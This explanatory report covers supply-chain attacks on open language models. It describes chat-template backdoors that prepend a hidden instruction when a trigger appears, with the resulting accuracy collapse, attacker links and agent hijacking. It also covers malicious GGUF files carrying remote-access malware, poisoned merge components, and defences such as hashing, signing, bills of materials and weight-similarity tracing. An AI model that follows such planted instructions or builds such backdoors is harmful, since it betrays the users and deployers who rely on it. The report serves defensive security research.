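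Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, made a backdoor this way. If the original template turns a conversation m into the text T(m), the altered template produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction, π, comes at the very beginning, where models learn to give instructions the most authority. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so an ordinary test can't reveal a difference.

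Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and models included a link chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Performance did not measurably change without the trigger. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

Results varied more for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the trigger made two models carry out the attacker's task 61% and 69% of the time, but a third did so only 19% of the time. That model often worked mainly on the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 1% for all three. A defence that marks text from emails and web pages as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction comes from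 the template.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

Criminals were using altered templates by November 2026. All five malicious models that Düzgün found had one. In three of them, a phrase in the user's message caused the template to add an instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other two carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control, placed after the weights in a part of the file that model-loading software doesn't read. Their templates made the model's output include a request to run a command that would extract the program.

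These models used GGUF, a format that packs weights and a chat template into a single file. Loading a GGUF file runs no hidden program, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues classed the format as not vulnerable to code injection. But the attackers found a way to get a person or an agent to run the program. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end, but safetensors models also come with chat templates, stored in a separate file.

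Anyone merging models needs to know which template the merged model will get. The documentation for Arcee's *mergekit* describes an "auto" setting that picks the most common template among the input models. In a merge of three models, this setting rejects an altered template if the two benign models share another one, but picks it if an attacker supplied two of the three models, as in TrojanMerge, and both carry the altered template.

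An older MergeKit default copies the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) from the base model, or from the first model in the recipe if no base is named. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer, so the order of the components could determine which template the merged model gets. MergeKit copies a template whole or not at all, regardless of the merging coefficients, so averaging a malicious component with nine benign ones would dilute its weights but not its template.

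Templates are at least readable, so comparing a template with the original developer's version would expose the fewer than ten lines that Fogel and colleagues' backdoor added. They note that many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. A scanner that looked for suspicious combinations of instructions would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, but an attacker who expected such a scan could disguise the logic.

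Manual review may be more practical than these limits suggest. In April 2026, the GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates, and reviewers would need to read each one only once. It is easier for someone making a merge to specify one of MergeKit's built-in templates and ignore the components' own.

### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a publisher posts a model's hash, anyone can recompute it from their own copy to check whether the file has changed.

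Hashes also help find copies. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün reported. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by comparing SHA-256 hashes, without downloading the model.

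A digital signature shows who published a file, which a hash alone can't do because an attacker can replace both the file and the hash next to it. The publisher produces the signature from the hash and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This works only if the publisher keeps the private key secret and users know whose public key they have.

Sigstore, a system that software developers already use, makes keys easier to manage:

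1. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms their identity.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key, typically for ten minutes.
3. The publisher hashes the model and signs the hash. *Sentry* (2025) describes this step for models and datasets.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which entries can be added but never removed.
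5. The publisher discards the key and uploads the signature with the model.

The log lets publishers notice signatures they didn't make. It also lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, rather than one an attacker prepared for them. These checks matter because researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could let an attacker upload files from someone else's account.

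Signing a model takes little computing time. On a large server, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.5 seconds. For the 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, it takes about 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and settings, which others may change later. Signing all these files together and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the paper's attack, but this practice is rare on open hubs.

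Few individual publishers have signed their uploads. Hugging Face has long let them sign each change to a repository, but Jiang and colleagues' 2023 study and a later one found that fewer than 2% of models used this feature. The figure may have risen since. Among large companies, NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes this as real adoption but notes that users still have to set up signature checks themselves when they download a model. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 described confirming a model's claimed publisher as an open problem.

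Signatures and hashes would protect people who merge strangers' components from two of the tricks described earlier. Unit 42 showed that an attacker can take over the name of a deleted account, and the uploader of two of Düzgün's models changed the models' templates after people had begun downloading them. If a merge recipe included each component's hash, the merge would fail in both cases because the files would no longer match their hashes.

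Signatures would not stop an attacker who signs a malicious component under their own name. The signature would be valid, but as Hugging Face explains, a signed file has a known origin and isn't necessarily safe. PoisonGPT's uploaders could have signed as "EleuterAI", and the user would still have had to notice the missing "h".

Merging also creates new weights with a new hash, so the components' signatures no longer apply. The person who made the merge can sign the result, but that signature doesn't show whether they checked the components. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with fine-tuned models and adapters, where several parties contribute parts and software may combine them only when the model runs.

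### Bills of materials for merges

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites CycloneDX's version for machine learning, which covers models and datasets and is now part of the international standard ECMA-424. CycloneDX is a project of the software security organisation OWASP.

To be useful for a merge, such a list would need to include:

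- the exact version and hash of the base model
- the same details for every component, including adapters
- the merging method, the coefficients and any random seed
- the source of the tokenizer and chat template.

A MergeKit recipe already contains several of these, and adding hashes would turn it into a much better record.

An auditor can check this record of the merge more easily than most claims about a model, because repeating a merge takes little computation, while repeating a company's training would take a great deal and probably give a different result. If the auditor follows the recipe and gets weights that differ from the published ones by more than rounding error, the recipe is wrong or incomplete. An undeclared fourth component, for example, would cause such a difference. DARE deletes weight changes at random, so repeating a DARE merge requires the original random seed.

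This check would establish that the list of components is accurate, but not that the components are harmless. It also would not verify how each component was made. If a publisher lists the datasets used to fine-tune a component, an auditor usually cannot confirm that list.

Cryptography offers limited help in tracing training data. A developer can publish a short commitment to a dataset and later prove that a certain record was or wasn't in it, without revealing the other records. This doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Anyone who receives the proof also learns whether the record was in the dataset, which is what an attacker would try to find out through membership inference.

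### Tracing a merged model to its components

Hugging Face displays the parents of many models, but it relies on uploaders to declare them in the model card, the description that accompanies a model. MergeKit automatically writes a basic card for each merge, but the user can edit or replace it and leave out a component, so the public record is incomplete. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets because little was known about how they were related.

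When the card is missing or false, an auditor can look for a component in the weights. Subtracting the base model from the merged model gives the total change, Δ. If a component's task vector, τ, is part of Δ, the two should point partly in the same direction, and their cosine similarity measures how much:

cos(Δ, τ) = (Δ · τ) / (‖Δ‖ ‖τ‖)

The expected value is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the merge combines N components with equal coefficients, and their task vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The similarity between Δ and any one of them is then 1/√N. If the merge used DARE and dropped a share p of the changes, it falls to √((1 − p)/N):

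| Components | Plain merge | DARE with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Even the lowest value in the table would stand out from the 0.042 that Zhang and colleagues measured between different image tasks. The table's values are calculations rather than test results, and real task vectors vary in length. A component with a small coefficient or a short task vector would be harder to find.

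An auditor is most likely to confuse a component with a different one that has the same skill. Pawlak and colleagues found similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between clean models for the same image task. A four-part merge that contained such a lookalike would have a similarity of about 0.55/√4, or 0.28, to the component the auditor was looking for, the same as a thirteen-model merge that contained the component itself.

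The auditor can separate these cases by fitting both candidates at once, finding the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ that bring λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ closest to Δ. In the simple case, the component that is present gets its true coefficient and the lookalike gets roughly zero.

Further fine-tuning after the merge makes Δ longer and reduces the similarity. Compression has the same effect. Many GGUF files store weights with as few as 4 bits each, and the rounding errors can be larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. These errors should mostly cancel out over many millions of weights, but the match would be weaker.

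A developer can also fingerprint a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The developer can then test a suspect model by entering the prompt, without access to the model's weights. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, so merging would probably weaken it, as it weakened BadNets. To prevent this, the developer could train the fingerprint on simulated merges, as RogueMerge does with its backdoor.

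An auditor could also compare the internal features that two models compute from the same inputs. But all the components of a merge share a base model, so their features are likely to be similar even when neither model contains the other. This comparison is therefore better suited to identifying the base model than to identifying a particular component.

### Finding every merge of a malicious component

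Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in X, a public adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, and an auditor has to find every model that contains X.

The auditor first saves a copy of X, since the uploader may delete it, and records its hash. Searching for that hash finds identical copies under other names, as it did for the file on Ollama. The search won't find models merged from X, because their weights are different.

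The auditor next looks for declared descendants by collecting every model card and recipe that names X, then every model that names one of those models, and so on until no new ones appear. Relying on names can wrongly implicate some models and miss others. For example, a recipe may have used an earlier, clean version of X, so the auditor also needs to check dates. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for flagged models, and an auditor could similarly search for programs that download X or its descendants.

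To find undeclared merges, the auditor has to compare weights. If there are 5,000 other complete models based on Llama 3.1 8B, at about 16 gigabytes each, they total 80 terabytes. That is less than half of the 179 terabytes of models and datasets that Zhao and colleagues scanned. The auditor can avoid reading most of this data by comparing only one of each model's 32 layers, as long as X changes that layer. A single layer has more than 100 million weights, which is enough to estimate the similarity precisely.

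Suppose an undeclared model has a similarity of 0.48 to X, close to the 0.50 expected for an equal merge of four components. The auditor then fits the model's weights as a combination of X and other public adapters. If X and three others reproduce the weights almost exactly, there is little doubt that the model was merged from those four.

A match can also be a false positive. If the attacker made X with LoRATK, any merge that contains the harmless adapter inside X would also resemble X. Comparing only the feed-forward weights, where LoRATK puts its backdoor, would distinguish such a merge from one that contains X, if the harmless adapter changes only the attention weights.

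An auditor who knows the trigger can then enter it into each model on the list and see whether the model still responds. If a text backdoor is meant to produce a fixed string, getting that string is strong evidence of the malicious component, since clean merges in the RogueMerge tests never produced it. A response to BadMerging's image patches is weaker evidence, because the patches often fooled merges that didn't contain the malicious component.

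A merge that doesn't respond to the trigger should stay on the list, because a backdoor that is too weak to work there could start working again in a later merge. For example, if two merges each contain X with a coefficient of 0.25, and someone adds both task vectors to the base model at full strength, X has a coefficient of 0.5 in the new model.

The auditor can't inspect private models directly. A company that merged X into an internal chatbot may not have published the weights or the recipe. If outsiders can use the chatbot, the auditor can try the trigger, but X may be present even if the trigger fails. If they can't, the auditor can only publish X's hash and names and hope that the company kept a record of the chatbot's components.

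### Has anyone attacked a merge outside research?

No public report appears to document an attacker using malicious weights to compromise a merged model outside research. The known attacks on Hugging Face users, such as the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer reported, relied on malware or altered templates. PoisonGPT had altered weights, but it was a demonstration and didn't target merging.

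This is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because the large surveys looked for other things. MalHug examined code, Düzgün's scan examined templates and hidden bytes, and Nguyen and colleagues started from a database that mostly covers unsafe files. Nobody has searched the weights of hundreds of thousands of models for backdoors.

There are reasons to think the attacks really are rare. Malware starts working as soon as the victim runs it and can steal passwords the same day. An attacker who poisons a component has to wait for someone to merge it and use the merged model, and must then find that model to exploit it, so a criminal who wants money has easier options. The attack makes more sense against a particular target, such as a company known to merge public components, but it would then leave fewer victims to report it.

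It would also be hard to recognise, because the file would pass a malware scan and the merged model would do well on ordinary tests. If the trigger appeared by chance, the user would see one strange answer and could easily mistake it for an ordinary language model error. Searching for the trigger is seldom practical. A tester can check many single-word triggers in one prompt, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows ten billion two-word phrases.

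The weight scanners described in the previous section might flag a suspicious component, but nobody has tested one on a whole hub. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that the industry lacks tools to reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models. Semgrep has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, but the experiments with RogueMerge support its assessment.

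Someone who finds a backdoor would still have to show that it was deliberate, rather than the result of a poisoned public dataset or an accident of merging. A convincing case would include the original component, a trigger that works on both that component and the merged model, and a comparison with the same merge made without the component. This requires the exact files, which an uploader can delete at any time, so people who merge public models should keep a copy of every component they use.
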